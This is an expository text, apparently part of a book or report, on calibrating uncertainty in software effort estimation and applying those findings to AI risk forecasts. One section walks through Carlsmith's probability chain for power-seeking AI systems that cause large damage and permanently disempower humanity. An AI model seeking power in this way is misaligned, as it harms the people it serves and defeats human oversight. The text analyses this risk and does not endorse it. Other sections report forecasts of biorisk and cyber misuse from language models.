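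Jørgensen and Sjøberg tested a similar method. They chose past tasks whose estimates were probably about as uncertain as the new task's, then used the 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors on those tasks as the limits of a 90 percent range, without assuming that the errors followed a bell curve. On 145 maintenance and development tasks, with each task's range based only on the errors on other tasks, their 90 percent ranges contained 85 percent of the outcomes and their 60 percent ranges contained 58 percent. When they assumed a bell curve for the same errors, the 60 percent ranges contained 81 percent, because most errors were small and a few were very large.

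They then compared the method with human judgement. Thirteen professionals estimated ten tasks that other people had already completed, and learned the actual hours after each one. On the last five tasks, the professionals' own 90 percent ranges contained 68 percent of the outcomes, while ranges calculated from each person's earlier errors contained 82 percent. The calculated ranges were about twice as wide. When the researchers adjusted the calculation so that its ranges also contained 68 percent of the outcomes, the ranges were still wider than the professionals', at 1.7 times the estimate compared with 1.3. The professionals apparently knew something about which tasks were uncertain that their past errors did not capture.

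The method works less well with few past projects, because the company can't estimate its typical error precisely. The next table shows how much wider the range in the example should be if the mean of 0.2 and standard deviation of 0.4 come from only a few projects.

| Past projects | 90% range for an estimate of 100 hours |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48 to 311 |
| 10 | 57 to 264 |
| 20 | 60 to 248 |
| Very many | 63 to 236 |

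A company that used the range 63 to 236 with only five past projects would have a hit rate of about 79 percent instead of 90. It could also use its smallest and largest past ratios as the limits, without assuming a bell curve. If conditions stay the same, the next project's ratio has a 90 percent chance of falling between those limits with 19 past projects, and a 67 percent chance with five.

Sometimes a company has good reason to think it has stopped underestimating, for example because it has changed how it estimates. In that case, Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest setting the average error to zero and keeping the spread, which gives a range of 52 to 193 hours for a 100-hour estimate. Managers may be tempted to make this adjustment every year, even without good reason.

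Thinking about past errors is not enough to correct narrow ranges if estimators don't calculate their ranges from those errors. Jørgensen and Moløkken gave 19 teams at a Norwegian company the same project to estimate, and had nine of them first write down how often similar projects had missed their estimates, and by how much. On average, these nine teams recalled that 34 percent of similar projects had overrun by more than 50 percent. Yet they were "almost sure", on average, that the new project would not exceed its estimate by more than 46 percent. The other teams gave nearly the same maximum, 50 percent above the estimate. The average minimum was 88 percent of the estimate for teams that had recalled past errors and 71 percent for the others, so the teams that had recalled past errors gave narrower ranges.

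### Asking the question in reverse

A manager can also choose the limits and ask the developer how likely the project is to stay within them. Developers then don't have to look unsure by naming a very high maximum. The question is also easier to answer from memory. Someone who recalls that one in ten past projects took more than 1.5 times the estimate can directly give a 10 percent chance of exceeding that limit, but would need several steps to work out a 90 percent maximum.

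Jørgensen compared two ways of expressing uncertainty at two Norwegian companies over about 18 months. On 47 randomly chosen projects, estimators gave a minimum and maximum with 90 percent confidence, and 74 percent of the outcomes fell inside that range. On another 23, they estimated the probability that the project would need more than half the estimated hours, and the probability that it would need less than twice as many. They were 88 percent confident on average and right 87 percent of the time.

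The match between confidence and hit rate is less exact than it looks. The 88 percent is an average of separate answers for the two limits, and someone who is 88 percent sure of each can be only about 76 percent sure that the result will fall between them. If the hit rate counts projects that stayed within both limits, the estimators were too cautious. The sample of 23 projects is also small. Still, on either reading the calibration was better than a 74 percent hit rate at 90 percent confidence. The projects with the reversed question also had larger estimation errors, so they were probably not easier.

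Half to twice the estimate is a very wide range, and the reversed question does much worse with narrow ones. In Gruschke and Jørgensen's *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, ten professionals stated how likely they were to finish within 10 percent of their estimate. On the first three tasks, they were 56 percent sure on average but succeeded 7 percent of the time. Even for the range from half to twice the estimate, they were 94 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time. Reversing the question probably helps mostly because it lets a manager choose realistic limits, which requires records of past errors.

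### What feedback achieved

Some groups of experts judge their uncertainty well. Jørgensen and colleagues mention weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races. They all make many similar predictions, find out quickly whether they were right, and can compare the outcomes with their predictions. Software developers usually get little of this feedback, so researchers have tried to provide it.

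Researchers at Simula randomly assigned 20 professionals to two groups of ten. Everyone estimated and completed the same five tasks on a web-based system. After each task, one group spent at least half an hour on a lessons-learned session. They were shown their estimation error and whether they had stayed within certain ranges, and wrote down what had gone wrong and what they would change. The other group went straight to the next task.

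The sessions did not help. On the last four tasks, the median error was 50 percent of the actual effort in the group with sessions and 49 percent in the group without, and both groups were about equally overconfident. Estimates improved over time in both groups, so a company that introduced the sessions without a comparison group could have credited them with the improvement.

The participants took the sessions seriously, writing about 1,000 words each. They sensibly planned to allow more time for testing, read the specification more carefully and expect unexpected problems, but none of them wrote that they should be less sure of their estimates. One developer was about 50 percent sure of staying within 10 percent of the estimate on each of the first three tasks, and missed that range all three times. Developers who missed like this typically lowered their confidence only slightly or not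 at all, and wrote about how to estimate better next time.

The ten professionals in Gruschke and Jørgensen's study were almost certainly the group without sessions, since the tasks and the average confidence on the first task are the same. The two results are therefore not separate evidence that professionals fail to learn. Only one of the ten clearly adjusted his confidence toward his results.

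Gruschke and Jørgensen also studied five students over 12 comparable small tasks, and three of them showed signs of learning. These three used explicit rules, based on how often they had stayed within a range before or on their error on a similar task. The other two relied on what felt right. Interviews showed that the students usually counted a task that ended five minutes outside a range as a success, and often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions. Five people are too few to show that the explicit rules caused the improvement.

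Feedback did help in an earlier experiment that Jørgensen describes. Professionals estimated 30 tasks from a telecommunications company and learned the actual hours after each. Their 90 percent ranges included the actual hours for 64 percent of the first ten tasks, 70 percent of the next ten and 81 percent of the last ten, so they were still overconfident after 20 tasks. They received the same kind of feedback as the professionals in the other studies, but on many more tasks and within a short time.

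The studies also differed in that people estimated others' work in this experiment and their own in the lessons-learned study. The Simula researchers tested whether this matters by showing 83 other professionals the 20 developers' estimates and results, and asking how likely each developer was to stay within certain ranges on the next task. On the fourth task, the developers' confidence in the range of 10 percent either side was 79 percent higher than their hit rate, while the outsiders' confidence was 14 percent lower. On the fifth task, both groups were overconfident, the developers by 175 percent and the outsiders by 71 percent.

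Someone who has just failed three times can still believe that the next attempt will go better, but an outsider has less reason to. A company could therefore have one person estimate the hours and another set the range. However, the comparison was not randomised, and the outsiders may also have done better because they only had to judge the record, not do the work.

### Ranges for AI forecasts

The upper limit of an AI forecast matters because, as with the maximum estimate for a project, someone has to prepare for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists unpredictability among the factors that make AI risks worse, since capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect and safety measures then lag behind.

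The four AI questions from the 2022 forecasting tournament allow a rough check of forecasters' ranges. If the probability a group gave to an outcome is the chance of a result at least that good, we can tell which of the group's ranges would have contained the outcome. A 90 percent range, for example, leaves 5 percent above its upper limit and 5 percent below its lower limit, so it contains any outcome with a chance between 5 and 95 percent.

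| Range | Hits expected out of 4 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 |

The 90 percent ranges look acceptable and the narrower ones don't, at least for the superforecasters. Since all four forecasts were too low, the ranges may have been wide enough but centered in the wrong place. Software ranges can also be centered in the wrong place, as with the 2,400-hour project. Four linked questions are too few to be sure, and these are the ranges of whole groups, so individual forecasters may have done worse.

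AI forecasters could also build ranges from past errors, but they have few to work with. The AI Digest survey for 2025 included four tests scored as percentages, and forecast errors can be compared across them using the share of problems that models still failed. The logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected failures has a mean of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.52, so models typically failed about 15 percent fewer problems than expected.

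Suppose forecasters now expect the best model to solve 80 percent of a new test by the end of the year. Correcting for past errors gives a median of 83 percent and a 90 percent range of 60 to 93. But four past errors give only a rough idea of the spread, and allowing for that widens the range to between 34 and 96 percent, so wide that few people would find the forecast useful. A forecaster could narrow it by noting that the best score on a test cannot fall, so the lower limit should be at least today's best score, though the upper limit would still be 96 percent.

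Even this range depends on next year's errors being like last year's. The following table shows what happens to a 90 percent range if they aren't. The range is based on very many past cases, with the mean of 0.2 and standard deviation of 0.4 from the software example.

| What changes | Actual hit rate of the 90% range |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| The average error reverses, from 0.2 to −0.2 | 74% |
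| The errors spread twice as widely around the same average | 59% |

In software, a company can reduce this risk by using only recent projects of the same kind. AI forecasters who do the same are left with even fewer cases. An advance that affects all tests at once would also make last year's errors a poor guide when people need the range most.

Forecasters can also overreact to their latest error. In the lessons-learned study, developers tended to underestimate one task and overestimate the next, and the swings were somewhat larger in the group that had lessons-learned sessions. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts fit this pattern, with one too high and the next too low, but two misses on different measures are weak evidence. Correcting for the average of many errors is safer than correcting for the latest one.

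### Giving better forecasters more weight

A panel can rely more on the people whose ranges have proved reliable, instead of correcting everyone's ranges. Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers, then combines their judgements on questions whose answers are not yet known. This works only if experts who do well on the first set also do well on the second.

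Jørgensen and Sjøberg published every range that their 13 professionals gave, so we can test on a small scale whether early hit rates predict later ones. Five people had four hits on the first five tasks, and nobody had five. On the next five tasks, those five people had a hit rate of 72 percent, compared with 65 percent for the other eight, who had one to three hits at first. Choosing the better group would have helped slightly, but its 90 percent ranges would still have been too narrow.

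Five questions are too few to identify good judges of uncertainty. Someone whose ranges contain the true value 90 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of getting at least four out of five. Someone whose ranges contain it only 68 percent of the time still has an almost even chance, so many overconfident people would pass the test.

The panel should also reward narrow ranges. The only professional whose ranges contained the actual effort on all of the last five tasks gave a range of 8 to 550 hours for a task that took 120. *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* (Jørgensen, 2019) proposes making estimates as informative as possible, provided they are calibrated.

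For AI, the questions with known answers could be ones about tests and company revenue that resolve within a year. A panel would need dozens of them, on subjects different enough that one advance could not decide them all. The weights might not change the result much. In the 2022 tournament, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups of participants could have been due to chance.

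Weighting forecasters by their past accuracy is also harder to justify for questions about the distant future. Accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions had almost no relation to views on long-run risk, so giving the accurate forecasters more weight would barely have changed the panel's risk estimate. A panel could give the forecasters with the best records more weight on next year's test scores, but those records are little evidence of who is right about 2100.

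## Breaking a forecast into parts

Forecasting panels have no track record on catastrophes in 2100, but their members may know something about parts of the question, such as how much a chatbot helps a beginner in a laboratory. Forecasters therefore often split a hard question, answer the parts and combine the answers. Software developers routinely do the same in bottom-up estimation, where they list a project's activities, estimate each one and add up the hours. In top-down estimation, they judge the project as a whole, usually by comparing it with finished ones.

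### Seven teams and two projects

In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen compared the two methods at a large consultancy. He paid the company for seven teams, each with a project manager and one or two developers. Every team estimated the same two company projects, one bottom-up and the other top-down. One project took 1,340 hours and the other 766, but the teams knew nothing about either project.

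The bottom-up estimates were more accurate for both projects. On the larger one they missed the actual hours by 23 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for the top-down estimates. On the smaller one the figures were 31 and 55 percent. But the top-down results depended heavily on what the teams could remember, as a regrouping of Jørgensen's data shows:

| How the team estimated | Number of estimates | Average error | Range of errors |
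|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down, remembering the hours of similar projects | 2 | 12% | 12% both times |
| Bottom-up | 7 | 26% | 1% to 52% |
| Top-down, without such a memory | 5 | 67% | 25% to 109% |

The teams spent 19 percent of their top-down discussions looking for similar projects, but the company's database was hard to use and nobody found a match in it. They also had no common measure of size, so they often couldn't settle whether an old project was bigger than the new one. Teams without a match mostly estimated some of the parts and then went by gut feeling.

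Two estimates is a very small sample, and the developers were used to working bottom-up. The projects were also small for this company, and 10 of the 14 estimates were too high. Jørgensen pointed out that forgetting an activity lowers a bottom-up estimate, which may have made some of these estimates more accurate.

Other studies give mixed results. In a 2002 study by Moløkken, professionals who estimated bottom-up were more optimistic than those who estimated top-down. Connolly and Dean's programming students gained accuracy from splitting the work in one experiment but not in another. In two experiments with office tasks, people who estimated tasks separately arrived at a higher total than people who estimated the same tasks together, which may be one reason for the disagreement. People in the first experiment tended to overestimate, and splitting increased the excess from 2–5 percent to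 9–10 percent. In the second they tended to underestimate, and splitting reduced the shortfall from 13–26 percent to 0–8 percent.

### Adding up the hours

On large projects, where estimates are usually too low, bottom-up estimators can lose this advantage by forgetting activities. A checklist helps them remember. In one comparison, estimates made with checklists were 10 percent too low on average, compared with 38 percent for the others, though teams that keep checklists may be more careful in other ways.

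Even a complete task list can give a total that is far too low, because working time has a long right tail. Suppose a project consists of ten independent tasks, each with a lognormally distributed duration, a median of 10 hours and a log standard deviation of 0.6. Each task's most likely duration is 10 × e^(−0.36), or 7.0 hours, and its mean is 10 × e^(0.18), or 12.0 hours. The table shows the totals a manager gets by adding up the ten most likely durations, the ten medians or the ten means.

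| Figure given for each task | Hours per task | Sum for ten tasks | Chance that the project takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 7.0 | 70 | over 99% |
| Median | 10.0 | 100 | about 78% |
| Mean | 12.0 | 120 | about 46% |
| Limit with a 95% chance of sufficing | 26.8 | 268 | under 0.1% |

If a developer correctly gives the most likely figure for every task, the project will still overrun by about 70 percent on average. If the developer also forgets two of the tasks, the estimates add up to 56 hours and the project takes more than twice that long.

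Only means add up correctly. The sum of the means is the mean of the total even when the tasks are linked, for example because one slow supplier delays them all. The last row's total of 268 hours is too high, because ten tasks will hardly ever all go badly. A budget of about 165 hours would be enough 95 percent of the time, so budgeting 268 wastes money. If the same cause slowed every task equally, though, 268 would be right.

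Overestimates and underestimates of individual tasks don't always cancel out. In one IT project with 443 tasks, developers overestimated 215 and underestimated 196, but the whole project took 3,130 hours, 15 percent more than the predicted 2,723. A task estimated at 30 hours runs 270 hours over if it takes ten times as long, but only 27 hours under if it takes a tenth as long.

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, found that experienced professionals gave totals that were inconsistent with their estimates for the individual tasks. They seemed to simply add up figures such as most likely values and range limits, which made the totals too low or too high, depending on the figures, and the ranges far too wide.

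### Listing more risks

An estimator may also try to be realistic by listing what could go wrong before naming a figure. Jørgensen tested this in four experiments in *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*. He randomly assigned participants to two groups. One named only the most important risk, or the three most important, while the other spent more time and listed more. Developers then estimated the hours for a small system and their chance of success. Norwegian project managers instead judged whether next year's project management conference would succeed.

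| Participants | Average number of risks, short and long search | Median estimate | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers in Ukraine | 2.5 and 3.0 | 160 and 150 hours | 80% and 80% |
| 49 developers in Vietnam | 1.0 and 3.4 | 120 and 80 hours | 80% and 85% |
| 50 developers in Poland | 1.0 and 4.1 | 316 and 200 hours | 70% and 80% |
| 29 project managers in Norway | 2.9 and 7.9 | none | 55% and 70% |

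Developers who spent longer looking for risks gave lower estimates, with equal or greater confidence. Four companies had already built the system that the Polish developers estimated, taking a median of about 700 hours, so the group that listed more risks was less accurate.

No single experiment is convincing, since the estimates varied widely and most of the differences could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when the results are pooled with a standard method for combining tests. If the longer search had no effect, differences this large in the expected direction would occur about 6 percent of the time for hours and 2 percent for confidence.

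Jørgensen's main explanation is that people name the worst risk first and finish with minor ones. In the Polish group with the longer search, 15 of the 25 first risks were rated highly severe, but only 3 of the 23 last ones were. People tend to judge an experience by its worst moment and its end. If they judge risk the same way, a developer who names one serious risk and stops will see the project as riskier than a developer who names the same risk and then goes on to trivial ones. A long list may also give people a feeling of control. In all three developer experiments, the group with the longer search rated its own competence higher. The experiments don't show which explanation is correct.

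Jørgensen deliberately chose simple systems, where a longer search for risks was unlikely to find anything important. On a project with a serious hidden problem, finding it should raise the estimate. He still recommends thorough risk analysis, but only after estimating the hours for a normal course of events. The estimator then lists the risks and adds hours for each, plus a reserve for unknown ones, so every extra risk raises the total. Jørgensen had not yet tested this procedure, but a small experiment in his earlier review of expert estimation offers some support. Thirteen professionals estimated the effort for a system and then listed reasons why they might be wrong. Nine raised their estimates and four lowered them, for an average increase of 10 percent.

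### Multiplying probabilities

For AI risk, the parts are usually events that must all happen before a catastrophe occurs, so forecasters multiply the estimates instead of adding them. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given that the first has happened.

The product of many probabilities is very sensitive to the value of each one. Six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent, six at 80 percent give 26 percent, and six at 50 percent give 1.6 percent. Independent errors partly cancel, so if each of the six figures is typically off by 20 percent of its value, the product is off by roughly 50 percent. But if a cautious forecaster sets all six figures 20 percent too low, the product is only about a quarter of the correct value.

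The best-known chain of this kind is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report concerns AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their situation well enough to see what they could gain from power. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each of six steps happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

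| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
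| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent, and in 2022 raised the overall figure to more than 10 percent. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps is enough to raise the result to 12 percent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 2 percent.

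### Do long chains push the answer down?

Critics object that splitting an event into enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of becoming the Republican presidential candidate, reasoning that Trump had to get through six stages with a 50 percent chance at each. Trump won the nomination. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy.

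Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can give too low a forecast, partly because people don't fully take the earlier steps into account. A candidate who has passed three stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the fourth should look easier. If the chance of passing the first of six stages is 50 percent, and the chance of passing each later one is 80 percent for a candidate who has passed those before it, the chance of passing all six is 16 percent. That is about ten times the result of using 50 percent for every stage. People also hesitate to say 98 or 99 percent, even for steps that are nearly certain. And a chain describes only one route to an event that may have several.

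Carlsmith's chain avoids some of this. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and the steps are broad, since none specifies which company builds the system or how it gains power. But the chain leaves out some routes. A careless developer might deploy a dangerous system even if safe ones are not much harder to build, and the chain includes no risk from that case. So even for a reader who agrees with all six numbers, 5 percent is a lower limit for the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070.

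Defenders of such chains can reply that the multiplication is correct, and that a forecaster who distrusts the result can check the inputs. One way to do this is to merge steps. Carlsmith's figures imply a 52 percent chance for the first two steps together, 26 percent for the next two and 38 percent for the last two. Someone who would give clearly higher answers to these broader questions has probably set some of the six figures too low. Another check is to write a chain for the opposite outcome. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that the good outcome, rather than the bad one, requires many things to go right. Six such things at 80 percent each would give a 26 percent chance of a good outcome and a 74 percent chance of a bad one. The probabilities from the two chains must add up to 100 percent, so a forecaster whose chains give a different total has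 to revise at least one of them.

Splitting a forecast into a chain of steps also shows where people disagree. Two people who put the risk at 5 and 50 percent may find that they differ mostly on how hard it is to build safe systems. They can then discuss that question, as forecasters do in adversarial collaborations on AI risk.

### Biological risk from language models

Experts on biological weapons can use more evidence for the individual steps. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They asked directly for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, instead of multiplying the chances of separate steps. They then asked again under various assumptions about what language models could do and which safeguards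 were in place.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if a model matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25 percent if AI instead enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

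Most participants expected models to reach the virologists' level on the test after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

The experts' answers show how much their risk forecast depended on this mistake. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5 percent if a model passes the test, and at 0.3 percent overall, can think the model has at most a 20 percent chance of passing, because 20 percent of 1.5 is 0.3. These are medians, which may come from different experts, so the calculation is only rough. But an expert who held both views would have to raise the overall forecast about fivefold on learning that a model had passed. Because the researchers had asked separately about the risk if a model passed, the 1.5 percent estimate was still usable even though the forecast of the date was wrong.

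In another study, the nonprofit Active Site tested one part of the problem directly by randomly assigning 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. They had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results.

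| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Experts in the earlier study underestimated how well models would do on a written test, but these forecasters overestimated how much models would help people in a real laboratory. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the furthest off, though 17 people is a small sample.

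After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and 30 of them left their forecast unchanged. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with language models and 5 percent without, the median rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. It would have risen fivefold if the forecasters had thought every outbreak required novices to succeed. The smaller rise roughly fits a forecast in which a third of the risk depends on novices with a chatbot and the rest on other causes, such as laboratory accidents.

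### Cyberattacks, parameter by parameter

Models of cyber risk split the problem further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a method in which experts estimate how AI would change each parameter of an attack scenario. For each parameter, they give a best guess and a range at each of five levels of AI capability, which are represented by benchmark tasks. A scenario can have tens of parameters. With 30 parameters, each expert would have to give 450 numbers and then revise them in a second round, so the experts work separately over a longer period to avoid fatigue.

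They also choose how confident they are in each range, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. Jørgensen's seven teams could do this too. On average they were 86 percent confident in their ranges, but only 43 percent of the ranges included the actual hours. That percentage was the same for both methods.

Small differences in the estimates also compound. Suppose a forecast multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage per attack. If AI raises each by a factor of 1.5, the total damage grows about fivefold. With factors of 1.3 it grows about threefold, and with factors of 1.7 about eightfold. Few experts could say which factor is right for an AI model that nobody has built yet.

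*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes models with thousands of such values. To fill them in, the researchers also tried simulated experts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of different cybersecurity specialists and had it answer as each of them. It made an estimate, considered what its range implied, and gave a revised answer. One human expert then reviewed all the resulting values for the effect of AI, looking for implausible ones. This review can catch gross errors, but the expert saw the model's number before judging it, so anchoring probably made moderate errors hard to notice. The simulated specialists may also make similar mistakes because they all come from the same model.

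*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests the reliability of panels of language models by comparing them with results on three cybersecurity benchmarks and with two human expert studies from 2025. The benchmarks are a real check because the answers are known. However, a panel that correctly predicts which hacking tasks a model can solve may still be wrong about how many hospitals will be attacked, and agreement with human experts is useful only to the extent that those experts are right.

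### Estimating the whole as well

Splitting a forecast is most useful when there is evidence about the parts that doesn't exist for the whole. For example, the laboratory trial tested one part of the biological risk within eight weeks, whereas nobody can run a trial of an epidemic. A forecast should have few enough parts for people to think about each one. People also need to know whether each figure is a mean or a most likely value, and which earlier events it assumes.

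In his review, Jørgensen recommends making a bottom-up and a top-down estimate independently, possibly with different people, so that the first figure doesn't anchor the second. If the estimates are far apart, he suggests gathering more information or asking additional experts, or else taking a simple average. If the developer who forgot two tasks arrives at 56 hours and a colleague remembers that similar projects took about 120, the gap is a reason to check the task list and ask what kind of figures it contains. The hours spent on past projects include forgotten work and bad luck, which is also the idea behind reference-class forecasting.

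For the risk of an AI catastrophe, there are no similar past cases to remember. A direct estimate of the whole risk is therefore like those of the five teams that had no similar project to recall, which were off by 67 percent on average. It can still help show when a chain of steps multiplies to too low a number. If someone's six steps multiply to 5 percent but their separate direct estimate is 20 percent, at least one of the numbers is wrong. They could merge steps or look for missing routes to catastrophe before averaging the two, and should publish both figures along with the average.

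## Delphi, planning poker and other group methods

The simplest way to combine several people's estimates of the same job is to take the median. Letting the estimators talk first may bring out something that only one of them knows, but a senior colleague who names a figure early can pull the others towards it. The Delphi method and planning poker are procedures for sharing what people know while limiting that pressure. Software researchers have compared planning poker and plain discussion with simple averages. Forecasters have tried long, structured discussion on a much harder question, the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

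### From Delphi to planning poker

RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military, developed the Delphi method in the late 1940s. A coordinator sends the same question to several experts, who answer separately and anonymously. The coordinator then sends them a summary of the answers, and they may revise their own. This repeats until the answers settle. According to Shape of Code's *Delphi and group estimation* (2021), RAND avoided round-table discussion, set no fixed number of rounds, and let experts give several answers with a probability for each. Anonymity keeps people from deferring to rank and makes it less embarrassing to change position. But the experts can't question one another, so the group loses anything the coordinator leaves out of the summary.

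In 1970 a researcher named Farquhar first applied the Delphi method to software. Boehm, who later created COCOMO, and his colleagues at RAND changed it in the early 1970s, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. In their version, Wideband Delphi, the experts meet to discuss the specification before anyone estimates. Each expert then gives the coordinator a figure privately, the coordinator shows the group how far apart the figures are, and the experts discuss the differences before another private round. The meetings reduce anonymity but let the experts ask one another what a requirement involves. Many textbooks recommend Wideband Delphi, but hardly anyone has tested it on software. In a study of 145 projects at an outsourcing company, three used Delphi, while project managers estimated 104 on their own.

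James Grenning, a programmer, proposed planning poker in 2002 as a quick method for teams that estimate many small tasks in one sitting. Each developer holds a deck of numbered cards, which the team uses to estimate each task in turn.

| Step | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| The customer's representative explains the task and answers questions | People estimating different tasks under the same name |
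| The developers discuss the work but mention no figures | Anchoring on the first number anyone says |
| Each developer privately picks a card | Copying the most senior person |
| Everyone turns over their cards at the same moment | Changing a figure after seeing the others |
| The people with the highest and lowest cards explain them | Averaging away a fact that only one person knows |
| Everyone picks again, until the cards roughly agree | Ignoring what the explanations brought out |

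If the cards still differ after a few rounds, the team can use the mean or median of the last one.

Grenning's deck had the numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, plus a card for tasks too large to estimate. The gaps were meant to stop arguments over precision that nobody had. Later decks typically run 0, ½, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 40 and 100. Tamrakar and Jørgensen, in *Does the Use of Fibonacci Numbers in Planning Poker Affect Effort Estimates?*, found that such a scale can anchor estimates. They asked 104 computer science students how many hours they would need to build a small website. The median was 20 hours among students who chose from every whole number up to 40 and 8 hours among those who chose from a scale with gaps, in each case the middle number of the scale.

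The deck had less influence on sixteen professionals in Nepal. They first estimated ten requirements alone, without cards, and then played planning poker in teams of four. The median team estimate was 6.75 hours with a deck running from 1 to 100 and 5 hours with the usual deck. Teams that rated their own skill as high for a requirement gave 5.5 hours with either deck, so the choice of deck seems to matter mainly when people don't know the work well.

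### Twenty estimates of one project

In the earlier study, 20 professionals estimated a project that took 2,365 hours, and nearly all gave ranges that were too low. After estimating alone for 45 to 60 minutes, they formed five groups, each with an engagement manager, a project manager, a user analyst and a programmer, and took about an hour to agree on a figure. Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003), in *Software Effort Estimation*, reported that the groups were less optimistic than the individuals. The full list of estimates is in the doctoral thesis by Moløkken-Østvold (2004, formerly Moløkken), *Effort and Schedule Estimation of Software Development Projects*. The table compares each group's agreed figure with the median of its members' first estimates.

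| Group | Members' own estimates | Median of the four | Agreed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 960 to 1,500 hours | 1,080 | 1,100 |
| B | 585 to 1,820 | 1,345 | 1,500 |
| C | 220 to 1,850 | 780 | 1,550 |
| D | 547 to 914 | 640 | 1,339 |
| E | 900 to 2,286 | 1,242 | 2,251 |

The medians average 1,017 hours, which would have meant an overrun of 133 percent. The agreed estimates average 1,548 hours, an overrun of 53 percent. Averaging could not have done as well, because it only cancels errors in opposite directions and all 20 people estimated too low. Group D agreed on a figure almost 50 percent above its members' highest estimate, which no average can produce.

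The groups seem to have reached their estimates by comparing lists of activities. Five participants said their own estimates were lower than the group's mainly because they had forgotten activities. Some groups also found activities that none of their members had listed. The effect can be large. Suppose a project consists of ten activities of 100 hours each, and each of four developers overlooks three of them at random. Each developer estimates 700 hours, so any average of their estimates is also 700. When they compare lists, an activity stays missing only if all four overlooked it, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent, so their joint estimate will average about 990 hours.

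If all four members are programmers who overlook the same three activities, such as user training, they will still estimate 700 after an hour of discussion. Mixed groups should therefore gain more from discussion than groups of similar people, but the experiment had only mixed groups, so it could not test this.

Most people accepted the result. Before the discussion, 11 of the 20 had estimated less than 1,000 hours. Afterwards only one did, a programmer who estimated 220 hours both times.

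This evidence has several weaknesses. All 20 people worked for one company and estimated the same project. Since everyone started too low, anything that raised the estimates would have looked like an improvement. No comparison group spent the extra hour thinking alone, and people may remember forgotten work simply because they look at a specification twice. A student experiment, *An experiment on software project size and effort estimation* (2003), suggests that discussion does more than remind people of forgotten work. Checklists and group discussion each improved the students' estimates in different ways, so they worked best together.

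According to Jørgensen's review on InfoQ, researchers have not documented group polarization in software estimation. In many psychology experiments on this effect, a group that leans towards a risky choice makes an even riskier one after talking, which suggests that a group of optimistic developers should talk itself into a lower estimate. A difference between the tasks may explain why this has not been documented. People in the polarization experiments usually choose between options they all understand equally well, so they have opinions to exchange but few facts.

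### Planning poker in use

Field studies of planning poker show smaller gains. In *Planning Poker*, Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold followed a team of 8 to 12 developers in Britain through four releases of a system for handling broadband orders. For the first two releases, someone suggested an estimate after the discussion and the others agreed or objected. For the next two, the team used planning poker. The median error fell from 33 to 25 percent of the actual effort. The next table divides the tasks by whether the team had done similar work before, with the number of tasks in brackets. A pair day is one day's work by two programmers at one computer.

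| Tasks | Median error, open discussion | Median error, planning poker |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, under 2 pair days | 42% (30) | 25% (21) |
| Familiar, 2 pair days or more | 25% (14) | 0% (16) |
| Unfamiliar, under 2 pair days | 50% (4) | 80% (7) |
| Unfamiliar, 2 pair days or more | 40% (3) | 58% (6) |

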